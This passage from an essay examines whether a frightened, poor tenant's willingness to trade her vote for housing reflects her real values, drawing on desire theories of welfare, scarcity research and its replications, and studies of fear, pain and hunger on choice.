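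In one of Heathwood's cases, two friends are both longing for the last slice of pizza. One of them lies that she is full and lets the other have it. She did what she most wanted in the behavioural sense, so a simple desire theory implies that she acted in her own interest. Heathwood thinks she plainly made a sacrifice, and his theory implies this too, because eating the slice was what attracted her. He also borrows the philosopher Warren Quinn's case of a man who turns on every radio he sees, though he doesn't care about hearing anything. Turning on radios does this man no good. A tenant so frightened that she would say yes to any official might be in a similar state.

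In another of Heathwood's cases, Lois overhears museum visitors talking about how horrible it would be for a dinosaur to eat them, and she calmly agrees that she wouldn't like it. If we measured the strength of her desire not to be eaten by what she would give up to satisfy it, it would be among the strongest she has that day. Yet forming that desire and having it satisfied doesn't make her day go any better. Hypothetical choices of this kind measure desire only in the behavioural sense. The housing survey asked the tenant to make such a choice, so on Heathwood's theory her answer shows very little about how much good the bargain would do her.

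Heathwood's theory doesn't filter out fear. The tenant's attraction to a home and her dread of the street are both genuine, and fear strengthens them. So her wishes this winter count for more on his theory than they would if she were calm, at least while they last. Missing later elections could still make the bargain bad for her overall.

A more basic limitation is that Heathwood is explaining welfare, and people value things other than their own welfare. The woman who gave up the pizza presumably valued her friend's pleasure, or her own generosity, and a listener who counted only what attracted her would miss that. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, gives the example of someone who would rather save 10,000 acres of rainforest than get an important boost to her career. Her preference doesn't have to mean that saving the forest would make her own life go better.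 Sobel proposes that when morality requires us to give weight to a person's concerns, she should decide, once informed, which concerns receive it. If the tenant wants a home for her children's sake, her wish could then count in full even if the bargain were bad for her.

### When the order of reflection matters

A person has to consider things in some order, and the order might affect what she wants after reflection. The question of what she would want may therefore have no definite answer, although anyone who asks it assumes that it does.

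Suppose the tenant is undecided. Using made-up numbers, we measure how much she cares about her vote from 0 to 100. She would keep it above 50 and trade it below 50, and she is at exactly 50. She plans to read a history of how people like her won the vote, which by itself would raise her score by 20, and interviews with people who lost their homes, which by themselves would lower it by 20. But whichever she reads first gives her a point of view, and anything that goes against it has only half its normal effect.

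| What she reads first | After the first | After the second | After reading both again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The history | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| The interviews | 30 | 40 | 30 |

She keeps her vote if she starts with the history, but trades it if she starts with the interviews. Brandt's remedy of going over the facts repeatedly widens the gap between these two preferences.

An obvious reply is that she is reasoning badly, since she shouldn't discount something just because it goes against her current opinion. Railton's ban on errors of thought would rule out the discount, and she would then end at 50 in either order. But not every effect of order looks like an error. Someone who reads the mystics before the sceptics may find the sceptics shallow, while someone who reads the sceptics first may find the mystics confused. Each may be responding reasonably to what she now understands. Rosati's choice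 between a religious and a secular life could easily be like this. Nobody knows how much of the disagreement would remain if people made no mistakes.

Hardship can influence which issues people consider first. A tenant with an eviction notice will probably start with housing, while a councillor with a secure home may start with democracy. If both reason well but still rank the two differently, the councillor can't dismiss the tenant's ranking as a product of fear while treating his own as a product of reflection, because each started where they did by accident.

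A theorist could count as good for a tenant only what she would want after every reasonable order of reflection. That makes the account more cautious, but it leaves many hard choices without an answer. An officer who uses reflection as evidence can accept such gaps. Murphy suggests that requiring less information might avoid Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms of full information, and the officer requires very little. He can check whether the tenant still wants the bargain after she has heard the court's real figure in more than one wording, talked to someone who has been evicted, and had a few quiet days. If she gives up the bargain however she goes about this, he has good evidence that this week's answer wasn't her considered view. If she still wants it after some ways of reflecting but not others, he can't claim to know her values better than she does.

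## What scarcity does to attention, judgement and priorities

The officer's checks depend on the tenant having a few quiet days to think. Someone who is always short of money may never have those days, and some psychologists think the shortage itself changes how she thinks. If they are right, an officer has a reason to doubt what poor people say they want, even when nothing in particular threatens them.

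### Two ways of thinking worse

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir set out this view, known as scarcity theory, in their book *Scarcity* (2013). The theory is about perceived scarcity, so it also covers a well-paid manager who is short of time.

The theory proposes two mechanisms. The first is reduced mental bandwidth. People have a limited capacity for reasoning and self-control, and worrying about money uses some of it up, even while they are doing something else. The second is tunnelling, in which people concentrate on managing whatever is scarce and neglect other things that matter. *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013) compares a poor person to an air traffic controller who is so intent on two planes about to collide that he loses track of the others.

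Both mechanisms would count against treating a choice as a considered value. A tenant with reduced bandwidth might have every relevant fact in mind and still compare them badly, because she isn't fit to reflect. A tenant who is tunnelling might reason well about the facts in front of her but leave out the next election, so her ranking would be incomplete. She might even judge rents and court dates better than most people do, while being worse than them at judging whether a home is worth a vote.

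The remedies differ too. Someone could correct the tenant's tunnelling in a minute by reminding her what she would lose, whereas reduced bandwidth calls for time, or help with some of her other worries. Reduced bandwidth would make her answer less reliable, but it would not be evidence that she secretly prefers the vote, because a person who reasons badly can overrate her vote as easily as underrate it.

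### The founding experiments

In *An exercise in self-replication*, Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir describe the five experiments they published in 2012, which started most of this research. To test whether scarcity alone could lead people to borrow too much, they randomly made people rich or poor within a game. In one game, Angry Blueberries, 68 players shot blueberries at targets for points. "Rich" players had 15 shots per level and "poor" players had 3. Some players could borrow shots from later levels, giving up two later shots for each extra one now.

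The poor players spent longer aiming. Among players who could not borrow, the poor also scored 2.31 points per shot, against 1.67 for the rich. When borrowing was allowed, poor players borrowed 24 per cent of their budget, against 2 per cent for the rich, and did worse than poor players who could not borrow. Shah and his co-authors saw the careful aiming as a benefit of tunnelling and the borrowing as a harm. In another experiment, players with few guesses in a word game did worse on a later test of cognitive control, which seemed to show reduced bandwidth.

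Mani and colleagues tested whether real money worries reduce bandwidth. They asked 101 shoppers at a New Jersey mall to think about financial problems, such as a car repair that cost either $150 or $1,500. While the shoppers considered what they would do, they took a test of abstract reasoning, in which they chose the shape that completed a pattern, and a test of cognitive control, in which they often had to resist their first impulse. The richer and poorer halves of the sample did about equally well after the cheap problems, but the poorer half did much worse after the expensive ones, while the richer half did just as well. The effects were large, at around 0.9 standard deviations. They didn't appear when the same numbers were used in problems unrelated to money, and they persisted when the researchers paid 25 cents for each correct answer.

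The second study followed 464 sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India, who receive their income once a year at harvest. Before the harvest, 78 per cent had recently pawned belongings, compared with 4 per cent afterwards. Their average score on ten reasoning problems rose from 4.35 before the harvest to 5.45 after it, and they completed a test of cognitive control faster and with fewer errors. Mani and colleagues report that food, work effort and stress did not explain the change. The improvement was nearly as large among farmers who had already harvested but had not yet been paid when first tested, so the labour of harvesting is unlikely to have caused it.

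None of these tests measured what anyone valued. Reasoning problems have right answers, and a low score shows that someone would find more of them too hard. To doubt the tenant's answer on these grounds, we also have to assume she would rank her home and her vote differently if she could think at full capacity. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence, because people who are too tired to finish a crossword can usually still say which of their friends they like best.

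### Repeating the experiments

In 2018 another team repeated the word-game experiment and could not reproduce the result. Shah and colleagues then repeated all five of their own experiments, most of them with about a thousand people. Of the 13 original analyses, nine gave the same result, two gave a much weaker one and two did not replicate. In the word game, the poor players now did slightly better than the rich on the test of cognitive control. The researchers suggest that the rich players may have been tired from solving many more puzzles. Poor players of Angry Blueberries again borrowed heavily, taking 20 per cent of their budget, compared with 3 per cent for rich players.

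O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, tested the wider field. From 198 articles that cited the 2012 paper, they selected those with experiments that could run online, and repeated 20 with samples two and a half times the original size. Only four of the 20 gave a statistically significant result, and in six the effect ran in the opposite direction to the original. In three of the four successes, people were made to think about a financial constraint and then given a financial or consumer decision. They found little evidence that such reminders affect cognitive ability.

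In *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2022) later withdrew one replication, which was not one of the four successes, because its materials differed from the original's. They also acknowledged that only 18 of the 20 original effects had been significant. Finally, they corrected analysis errors that Shah, Mullainathan, Shafir and Jiaying Zhao had found in two of the replications, which barely changed the estimates.

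These failures make it hard to believe that a short reminder of hardship changes the way comfortable people think in general. They are weaker evidence about the tenant, who is already living with hardship. O'Donnell and colleagues point out that some of the largest effects come from groups that are hard to reach online, including the Indian farmers.

### Why the poor players borrowed more

A result can survive replication and still have a different explanation from the one its discoverers gave. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) uses the original data from the blueberry game to show this. Each level had seven targets, which disappeared when hit, so later shots earned less. Poor players had to stop after three shots, but rich players could keep shooting at the remaining targets.

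Suppose, with made-up scores, that two equally good players earn 3, 2 and 2 points with their first three shots and 1 point with each of the next three. The poor player has to stop after three and averages 7/3, or 2.33. The rich player takes all six and averages 10/6, or 1.67. Neither is more focused than the other. The real players who could not borrow look much the same:

| Points per shot | Poor players | Rich players |
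|---|---|---|
| First shot of a level | 2.80 | 2.91 |
| Second shot | 1.93 | 1.77 |
| Third shot | 1.92 | 1.73 |
| Whole game | 2.31 | 1.67 |

The poor players' advantage disappears over the three shots that both groups could take. The original experiment, with 68 players, was too small to rule out a real difference on those shots, but the larger replication by Shah and colleagues ruled out a meaningful one. The poor players did aim for longer, but since this earned them nothing, we can't tell whether they were concentrating or just hesitating.

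The borrowing has a similar explanation. Players could borrow only after they had used up a level's shots, so poor players faced the decision on 45 per cent of levels and rich players on 2 per cent. When they did face it, the poor borrowed 69 per cent of the time and the rich every time. The last comparison is shaky because few rich players ever faced the decision, and those who did may have been unusual.

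Pesch and her co-authors ran a new version of the online game with 174 people that gave everyone the same number of chances to look ahead. On each of the first ten levels, players could give up shots to insure points that a drought might later destroy. Eight of the ten insurance policies were worth buying. If scarcity makes people neglect the future, the poor players should have bought fewer of the good policies. They bought 4.74 on average, against 4.92 for the rich, a negligible difference, and they were less likely than the rich to buy the bad ones. The sample was smaller than the researchers had planned, and they changed their preregistered method of analysis. Points in a game are also very different from money needed for rent.

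tho Pesch and colleagues have a further complaint, that nobody has said clearly which things lie inside the tunnel. Borrowing could count as part of managing a scarce resource or as a distraction from it. Without a rule fixed in advance, a supporter of the theory can credit every good decision by a poor person to focus and blame every bad one on neglect.

Scarcity can change the task a person faces as well as her mindset. A diner with $12 has to add up the prices on a menu, unlike a diner with $200. In an eye-tracking experiment of this kind, people with small budgets spent more of their time looking at prices and less looking at information about a discount, but they were no less likely to ask for the discount. The harder arithmetic is enough to explain where they looked, without a change in mindset.

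If poor tenants agree to more bad bargains than rich ones, this may be partly because they face more of them. Interviewers don't ask people who own their homes outright what they would give up for housing.

### Zambia, Singapore and rural China

Games don't settle what scarcity does to people who live with it. In *Poor and Rational* (2022), Dietmar Fehr, Günther Fink and Kelsey Jack studied a well-known bias among farmers in Zambia. People tend to keep whatever they have been given, even when they could swap it for something they would otherwise have liked as much or more. When two items are handed out at random, about half the recipients should want to swap, but usually far fewer do. Across 5,842 trading decisions, tighter budgets reduced this bias, whereas it should have grown if scarcity simply made judgment worse.

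One explanation is that a mistake does more harm when money is short, so the swap is worth more thought. Someone who keeps an item because it was handed to her reveals little about her tastes, so in this respect the farmers' choices were better evidence of what they wanted when they had less. Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan had earlier claimed that people short of money are less easily swayed by how a price is presented. That claim is consistent with this explanation but less secure. FORRT's *Scarcity Frames Value*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one failure and one success. Choosing between two household goods is also much easier than comparing a home with a vote, so the farmers' result may not extend to harder choices.

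Evidence from Singapore supports scarcity theory. Ong, Theseira and Ng (2019), in *Reducing debt improves psychological functioning and changes decision-making in the poor*, followed 196 people in low-income households after a charity unexpectedly paid off up to 5,000 Singapore dollars of their debts. The same amount of relief cleared several debts for some people and only one for others. Each additional debt cleared improved cognitive functioning by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It also made people 11 per cent less likely to show anxiety and 10 per cent less likely to be present-biased. The amount paid off had no effect on anxiety or choices.

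If people had just needed cash, as the people nearing payday seem to have done, the amount of debt relief should have mattered most. Ong and colleagues conclude that each debt takes up mental bandwidth because people have to remember and manage it. The researchers tested people before the relief and again three months later, according to *Debt reduction improves psychological and cognitive function, enabling better decision-making* (2019), an account from their university, NUS, so the improvement was more than momentary.

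But the relief was not random, because social workers decided which debts to put forward. *Reducing Debt Improves Psychological Functioning and Changes Decision Making in the Poor* (Ong, Theseira and Ng, 2017), an early draft, acknowledges that a randomised programme would have been better. It also mentions that each creditor may sue or cut off a service such as electricity. Clearing a debt therefore removes a real danger as well as something to think about, and people may have become calmer and more patient because they were safer.

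Two 2026 studies come from poor rural areas of China. The first, *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* (Zhu, You and colleagues, 2026), asked 479 adults to imagine either expensive problems, such as having to raise 20,000 yuan within a week, or cheaper ones, such as having to raise 1,000 yuan. In Yunnan province, those who imagined the expensive problems answered 54.6 per cent of reasoning questions correctly, compared with 61.5 per cent for the others. In Shaanxi, where participants' incomes were less than half as high, the expensive problems caused an equally clear rise in worry but did not lower reasoning scores.

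Zhu and her co-authors suggest that people in Shaanxi may be used to hardship, or that poverty had already lowered their scores so far that worry could not lower them further. The second explanation doesn't fit the scores well, because people in Shaanxi who imagined the cheap problems got 58.4 per cent right, close to the figure in Yunnan. The researchers analysed the two provinces separately, so the contrast between them is less certain than the drop in Yunnan.

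The findings about choices matter more here. Worry did not make people in either province significantly more present-biased about money or health. It did make people in Yunnan more cautious about a hypothetical vaccine, with 82.1 per cent choosing the safest option, compared with 64.6 per cent of the others. So reasoning got worse, but most of the measured preferences did not change significantly, and the one that did became more cautious. The choices were all hypothetical, the data date from 2022, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

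The other study, *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* (Huang and Zhu, 2026), surveyed 468 people in Yunnan once. Those who felt shorter of money rated their own planning, attention and self-control lower. But felt scarcity had no significant overall link with patience or willingness to take risks in choices that paid real money. A single survey can't show whether the felt scarcity or the lower self-ratings came first. The scale for felt scarcity also includes the statement "I do not take future expenses into account", so it partly measures poor planning.

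The evidence for reduced bandwidth is therefore stronger than the evidence for tunnelling, although it varies a good deal from place to place. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found a moderate effect of financial scarcity on cognitive performance. The effect was larger when hardship was more severe, but it shrank sharply once the analysts accounted for education.

### Whether scarcity changes priorities

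In the 1970s, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed the scarcity hypothesis, which is about what people prioritise, whereas scarcity theory is about how they think. Inglehart's hypothesis holds that people give the highest priority to whatever is in short supply, so those who lack safety and income put these first, and those who have them turn to goals such as self-expression and a say in public life. He added a socialisation hypothesis, that a person's basic priorities mostly reflect the conditions she grew up in and change slowly afterwards.

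Inglehart tested this by asking survey respondents to choose the two most important aims for their country from a list of four: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting freedom of speech. He called people who chose the first two materialists and people who chose the last two postmaterialists. In surveys of six western European countries in 1970, materialists greatly outnumbered postmaterialists among the oldest people, who had lived through war and depression. The two groups were about the same size among the youngest adults. Later surveys found that the difference between generations persisted as they aged, which suggests that people don't simply become materialists as they get older.

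Critics doubted that the question measured lasting values. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that the list mentioned prices but not jobs. When unemployment replaced inflation as the main worry in the 1980s, people stopped choosing prices but could not choose jobs instead, so the change in economic worries made some of them look like postmaterialists. In 1999 Clarke and several colleagues replaced the statement about prices with one about jobs, which changed how the question classified people. Raymond Duch and Michaell Taylor argued in 1993 that education and current economic conditions explain the answers better than conditions in childhood do. Inglehart and Paul Abramson replied that the gap between generations had lasted through good and bad years.

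Even if Inglehart is right about the survey, "priority" is ambiguous. He compared his scarcity hypothesis to the economic principle that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. On that reading, a poor person who puts income first is making a constrained choice, like the tenant who took $10 now because she had only $50 for the week. Inglehart's question can't distinguish a constrained choice from a real change of values, because people rank a country's aims in whatever circumstances they are in at the time.

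The socialisation hypothesis does imply a difference in values. If it is correct, a tenant who grew up secure and has voted for twenty years is unlikely to have stopped valuing the vote in three weeks, whatever she tells the interviewer. A woman who grew up poor might rank safety above having a say for the rest of her life, even when she has enough.

### From poor people in general to one tenant

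An officer can't infer one tenant's state of mind from a group average. The largest effect described above is a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. Even with a gap that size, if scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a person picked at random from the worse-scoring group will outscore one picked from the better group about one time in four. Most of the later effects are smaller, so the groups overlap more. These effects are also on reasoning scores, and the link between those scores and what people want is weaker still.

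So poverty alone isn't a good reason to disregard what she says. The officer can reasonably take her answer as evidence that a secure home matters enormously to her, and that she would rank it above voting given the danger she believes she is in, but he can't infer that voting means little to her or that she would make the same choice if she had somewhere to live.

He can also check for the two faults in her case. To test for tunnelling, he can ask what she thinks she would lose with her vote. Suppose she says that the councillors who set housing policy ignore people who can't vote, and that she would hate to sit at home on election day, but that she would still take the flat. Then she has left out nothing obvious, so tunnelling no longer explains her answer. If the question changes her mind, her first ranking was incomplete. Reduced bandwidth is harder to detect in a conversation. He could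 deal with a couple of her other problems for her, such as a disputed electricity bill, and ask her again the following week.

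## What fear, pain and hunger do to choices

Sorting out an electricity bill might make it easier for the tenant to think, but she would still be afraid of losing her home. Fear is partly a bodily state, like pain or hunger, and it may change what a person wants even when she has the facts and the time to consider them.

### Strong feelings and settled tastes

In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist George Loewenstein groups hunger, thirst, pain, craving and strong emotions as "visceral factors". Each feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and changes how much a person wants some things compared with others. For example, hunger makes food more attractive, and fear makes escape more attractive.

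Loewenstein distinguishes visceral factors such as fear, pain and hunger from tastes. Tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, and alter behaviour permanently when they do, whereas visceral factors rise and fall quickly with a person's circumstances. On this account, the tenant's fear is neither a belief about her chances nor a new value, though it may affect her answer as much as either would.

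As a visceral state grows stronger, a person will give up more of everything else for a little of whatever would relieve it. Interrogators know that a prisoner may trade years of freedom for an extra hour of sleep. The person also becomes impatient, but only about the thing she craves. A hungry woman will take a small meal now over a large one tomorrow, but Loewenstein expects hunger to have little effect on how she chooses between money now and money later, provided she can't spend the money on food. If he is right, fear of eviction should make the tenant short-sighted about housing but have little effect on her other decisions, whereas reduced bandwidth would affect them all.

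He states the claim about impatience formally. Let v(x, a, t) be the value of an amount x of some good after a delay t, when the visceral state at that time has intensity a. Then

if a* > a and v(x, a, 0) = v(x*, a, t), then v(x, a*, 0) > v(x*, a*, t)

Suppose a man who is slightly hungry today and will be slightly hungry tomorrow is indifferent between one bowl of soup now and two tomorrow. If he is very hungry on both days instead, he will take the one bowl now. If hunger only doubled the value of each bowl, he would still be indifferent. An experimenter can test for this change in preference without deciding what the man ought to want.

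Some of Loewenstein's other claims do depend on that decision. He says that strong feelings make the value a person's behaviour implies differ from the value the person "views as in his or her self-interest". The two clearly differ for a former heroin addict who rushes out to buy the drug while knowing it will be a disaster. They may not differ for the tenant, who could sincerely think, while frightened, that the bargain is in her interest. Loewenstein also does not regard every effect of a feeling as a distortion, since it makes sense to take painkillers when in pain. He thinks people handle mild feelings reasonably well and do worse as the feelings intensify, until they stop deliberating altogether, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

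### Guessing what one would want in another state

People also underestimate how much feelings they don't have at the moment would affect them. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Changing Places*, call the resulting mistakes empathy gaps. In a cold-to-hot gap, someone calm or well fed underestimates how fear or hunger would change her. In a hot-to-cold gap, someone with a strong feeling underestimates how different she will be once it passes.

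Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found both in an experiment published in 1998. They asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when they were hungry. The snack was due at one of those two times. The table shows the share who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

| When they chose | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when full |
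|---|---|---|
| While hungry | 78% | 42% |
| While full | 56% | 26% |

When choosing a snack for an afternoon when they would be hungry, the workers who had just eaten picked fruit more often than the hungry workers did. The hungry workers picked chocolate more often for a time when they would be full. Everyone knew when the snack would arrive, and a few hours without food was enough to change what they chose.

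Van Boven and colleagues describe a similar study of thirst. Researchers stopped people at a campus gym, either just before or just after vigorous exercise, and asked them to imagine being lost in the woods without food or water. Of those asked before exercising, 61 per cent thought thirst would bother them more than hunger, compared with 92 per cent of those asked afterwards. The two groups can't both be right, but the study doesn't show which was closer, because nobody was lost.

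To find out who is mistaken, researchers have to put somebody in the situation. In another of their experiments, some students faced a real choice about whether to dance to "Super Freak" in front of a large audience for $5, while others only imagined the choice. The students who only imagined it overestimated how willing people would be to dance, so in this case at least, the calm students were wrong.

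Van Boven and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have demonstrated the hot-to-cold gap less often than the cold-to-hot gap. They suspect this is because the cold-to-hot gap matters more for addiction and other problems of behaviour in the heat of the moment. So there is better evidence that a calm official will misjudge a frightened tenant than that the tenant will misjudge how she will feel once she is calm. Anyone who dismisses the tenant's answer because she will soon feel differently is relying on the smaller body of research.

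Empathy gaps also weaken the test drawn from Jeffrey's model, which compares the tenant's answer now with what she would have said last year about facing eviction. The two answers might differ only because she couldn't imagine last year how the threat would feel, even if her values haven't changed.

In Van Boven and colleagues' model, people guess how others would feel by guessing how they themselves would feel and then adjusting for differences. Their paper cites a 2012 study in which people standing outside in a Michigan winter were more likely than people indoors to expect a lost hiker to suffer from the cold. The effect disappeared when the hiker held opposing political views. Similarly, an official who thinks of tenants as a different sort of person might not draw even on his own experience of fear when he tries to imagine theirs.

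### Anaesthesia before, during and after labour

In the best-known study of a preference that reverses and then returns, *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked 18 women how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia during childbirth. He asked roughly a month before the birth, at several stages of labour and roughly a month afterwards. Before the birth and in early labour, the women tended to prefer avoiding anaesthesia. In active labour, their preferences shifted towards avoiding pain, and a month after the birth they had shifted back.

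Christensen-Szalanski attributed the reversal to a form of present bias, which would lead a woman to plan to endure pain next month but refuse to endure it once it arrived. Loewenstein objects that present bias should have made some women change their minds as labour approached, and none did until it began. He thinks the pain itself changed their minds, which is plausible, although with 18 women and so few interviews before labour, an earlier change would have been easy to miss. He also notes that women who had given birth before reversed their decisions too, so having felt the pain once did not make them much better at predicting its effect.

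A woman who is not in pain may make the same mistake before and after giving birth, by underestimating the pain beforehand and forgetting how bad it was afterwards. The calm preference may therefore be mistaken even though the women expressed it both times. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a woman values giving birth with anaesthesia at 60, and giving birth without it at 100 minus a number for how bad the pain is. Anaesthesia is then better for her if that number is above 40.

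| When she is asked | What she thinks the pain costs | Without anaesthesia | With anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month before | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| In active labour | 55 | 45 | 60 |
| A month after | 35 | 65 | 60 |

Her values are the same throughout. If the pain really takes 55 off her rating of a birth without anaesthesia, she judges correctly only during labour. Suppose instead that the pain takes off 30 all along, and that during labour she loses sight of most of her reasons for avoiding anaesthesia. The 100 then falls to 75 and she again rates a birth without anaesthesia at 45, but her calm answers are now the better ones. Christensen-Szalanski's record of which option each woman preferred, and when, would be the same in both cases.

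Her feelings about the birth in the months afterwards are also hard to interpret. Kannan, Jamison and Datta observe that many women who choose natural childbirth end up asking for an epidural, and that being unprepared for one can add to their disappointment. Kuipers and van Beeck (2022), in *Predictors associated with low-risk women's pre-labour intention for intrapartum pain relief*, likewise say that unmet intentions can lead to negative emotions. A woman might be disappointed because she acted against something she deeply values, but she might also feel she had failed at a plan, or be angry that nobody warned her the plan might change. Nor can we tell from the pattern of reversals which of her preferences a midwife should have followed.

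### Six months of hunger

In the Minnesota starvation experiment of 1944–45, the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues gave 36 healthy young volunteers, all conscientious objectors, about half their usual food for 24 weeks. The men lost about a quarter of their body weight. They talked and dreamed about food, collected recipes, lost interest in sex and withdrew from one another. Many still felt hungry after enormous meals in the months after the experiment.

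This looks like the narrowing that Loewenstein describes, but part of his account fits less well. According to him, people in a strong visceral state will give up almost anything to relieve it, yet most of these men kept to the diet. They had volunteered because they wanted to help doctors feed starving civilians after the war. When Leah Kalm and Richard Semba interviewed 18 of them nearly sixty years later, all said they would do it again. Hunger had dominated what they thought about and longed for from hour to hour, but most of them kept the commitment that had led them to volunteer.

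The men had unusually strong convictions and knew when the hunger would end. Their memories may also have softened over six decades. A hungry person who doesn't know when the hunger will end might give up much more of what they value than these men did. Even so, the experiment is a reason to doubt that someone who thinks only about food or rent has stopped caring about everything else.

### Fear and the willingness to take risks

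Unlike hunger, fear is usually about something that may not happen. It can therefore change a person's choices by making the danger seem more likely, even if she cares about the same things as before. Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, designed an experiment that separates this effect from a change in what people care about.

Researchers recruited 162 financial professionals at a trade fair. Half watched a chart of a rising stock market and answered questions about how they would invest in a boom, while the others watched a falling market and answered questions about a crash. Each person then received 200 Swiss francs, about $220, and decided how much to stake on a draw from a box. A yellow ball would pay two and a half times the stake, and any other colour would lose it. In one version the box held one yellow ball and one red ball, so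 everyone knew the chance of winning was half. People who had been thinking about a crash staked 45 per cent of the money on average, compared with 58 per cent for those thinking about a boom.

Different estimates of the danger can't explain that difference, because the odds were fixed and known. In a version with unknown odds, the shares were 42 and 50 per cent, and the two groups' guesses about the number of yellow balls did not differ significantly. Cohn and colleagues conclude that the professionals had become less willing to take risks. The crash group reported more fear, which accounted for part of the effect. But without a neutral group, the study can't show whether the crash made people more cautious or the boom made them bolder.

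In a second experiment, they threatened 41 students with painful electric shocks during some investment decisions and with mild ones during others. The threat of painful shocks lowered the average stake from 54.5 to 50.8 per cent of the money in the first half of the session, and from 48.7 to 44.0 per cent in the second. Expecting a painful shock lowered the stakes, but having just felt one had no such effect. The students had only a rough idea of the odds, so the threat may also have made them more pessimistic about winning. But the effect was no smaller in the second half, when they knew more about the odds, which counts against that explanation.

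Other researchers have struggled to repeat the result with the stock-market charts. Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann's *Countercyclical risk aversion* found that the charts had no effect on students' investments. But the charts didn't reliably change the students' emotions either, so the study doesn't tell us much about fear. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019) give a stronger reason to doubt the result. In a series of experiments with more than 1,900 people, they found no systematic effect of such reminders on risk taking. People who felt better overall took more risks, but fear in particular did not seem to explain the difference.

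Studies that induce emotions have produced conflicting results, even about the direction of the effect. Conte, Levati and Nardi (2018), in *Risk Preferences and the Role of Emotions*, induced joviality, sadness, fear and anger, and found that all four made people more willing to take risks. Masters (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, compared a standard method of frightening people with a more natural one based on a real event. The effects on later choices appeared only in men, and participants' reports of their emotions cast doubt on some of the links that earlier researchers had claimed. An official who has read only Cohn and colleagues would therefore be too confident about how fear affects a tenant's willingness to take risks.

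Real violence may affect choices more dependably than a chart does. Bogan and Yonker (2021) found that mutual funds exposed to mass shootings reduced their risk compared with similar funds. The reduction lasted about three months and was strongest among managers from groups that tend to report more fear of shootings. But a fund's holdings depend on both its managers' expectations and their feelings about risk, and these data separate the two less cleanly than an experiment with two balls in a box does.

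In a study of Afghan civilians published in 2014, Michael Callen and three colleagues asked people to recall a frightening, happy or neutral experience and then choose between options with stated odds. Some choices included a guaranteed payment, while others were between two gambles, so the researchers could measure how much extra people would give up for certainty itself. A few minutes of recalling fear increased this premium, but only among people whose area had seen violent attacks, possibly long before the study.

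Their result suggests another explanation for the tenant's answer. Suppose she starts with the values she had when calm and informed, 80 for keeping her vote and 70 for the bargain. The bargain guarantees her a home, while keeping her vote is a gamble. If fear adds 12 points to anything certain, the bargain is worth 82 and she takes it. Fear has made her less willing to gamble, perhaps only temporarily, but it hasn't changed her estimate of the danger or her regard for voting.

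Studies of the pandemic have not settled how far this applies to long emergencies. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* reviews the evidence and calls it inconclusive. Most studies find some change, but the results can depend on whether researchers offer people real money or ask them to rate their own attitude to risk. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* reports that Italians tested in several periods of crisis were unusually drawn to outcomes that were certain, which resembles the Afghan result. But it compared them with different people tested in quieter times, so it doesn't show that anyone's attitude changed.

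### Liberty and security after an attack

Choices about money are very different from a choice about the vote. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed Americans about trades closer to the tenant's, such as whether they would accept limits on civil liberties in return for security. People who felt more threatened were willing to give up more liberty. But those who distrusted the federal government were much less willing, even when they felt threatened, and Black Americans were less willing than white Americans. The answers depended partly on whether people thought the government would use the added powers well, which is a belief about what they would get in return.

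A single survey of this kind can't show that the threat caused the answers. "Feeling threatened" might also mean expecting another attack or being afraid of one. Leonie Huddy and three colleagues separated the two in a 2005 study and found that they were linked to opposite opinions. Americans who thought another attack likely, but were not very anxious, tended to support military action abroad. Those who were highly anxious were less supportive of it and more inclined to keep the country out of foreign affairs.

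Fear can raise a person's estimate of risk. Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues ran an experiment with a national sample soon after the September 11 attacks. People prompted to feel afraid about terrorism gave higher estimates of various risks than people prompted to feel angry. So a frightened person's choice can follow reasonably from her beliefs even though those beliefs partly reflect her fear.

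In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who thought the average person would need to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism fell from 55 per cent soon after the September 11 attacks to 40 per cent in 2011. This does not necessarily mean that Americans came to value liberty more. Pew asked whether the sacrifice would be necessary, so someone who valued her liberties above almost everything could have said yes in 2001 and no in 2011 because the danger looked smaller.

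Marcella Alsan and her colleagues asked more directly about such trades during the pandemic, in surveys covering 15 countries. Many people were willing to give up rights for better public health, especially those more exposed to health risks. Poorer people were less willing, the opposite of what one might infer from the tenant's answer. New information also changed people's attitudes, so those attitudes depended at least partly on beliefs. Overall willingness fell as the pandemic went on and then levelled off, while the link between a person's worry about health and her willingness to trade stayed about the same. The simplest explanation is that people grew less worried but kept roughly the same view of how much liberty to give up in response to a given danger.

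Threats also push people's politics in different directions. Mark Brandt and his colleagues (2021) analysed answers from about 60,000 people in 56 countries and territories. Worry about violence tended to go with more right-wing views on cultural questions, while economic worry tended to go with more left-wing views on economic ones. These links varied a good deal from country to country, and the researchers mostly could not explain why. People seem to move towards whatever they think will protect them from the particular danger they face, as we would expect if many of them were making constrained choices.

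### Whether the values themselves move

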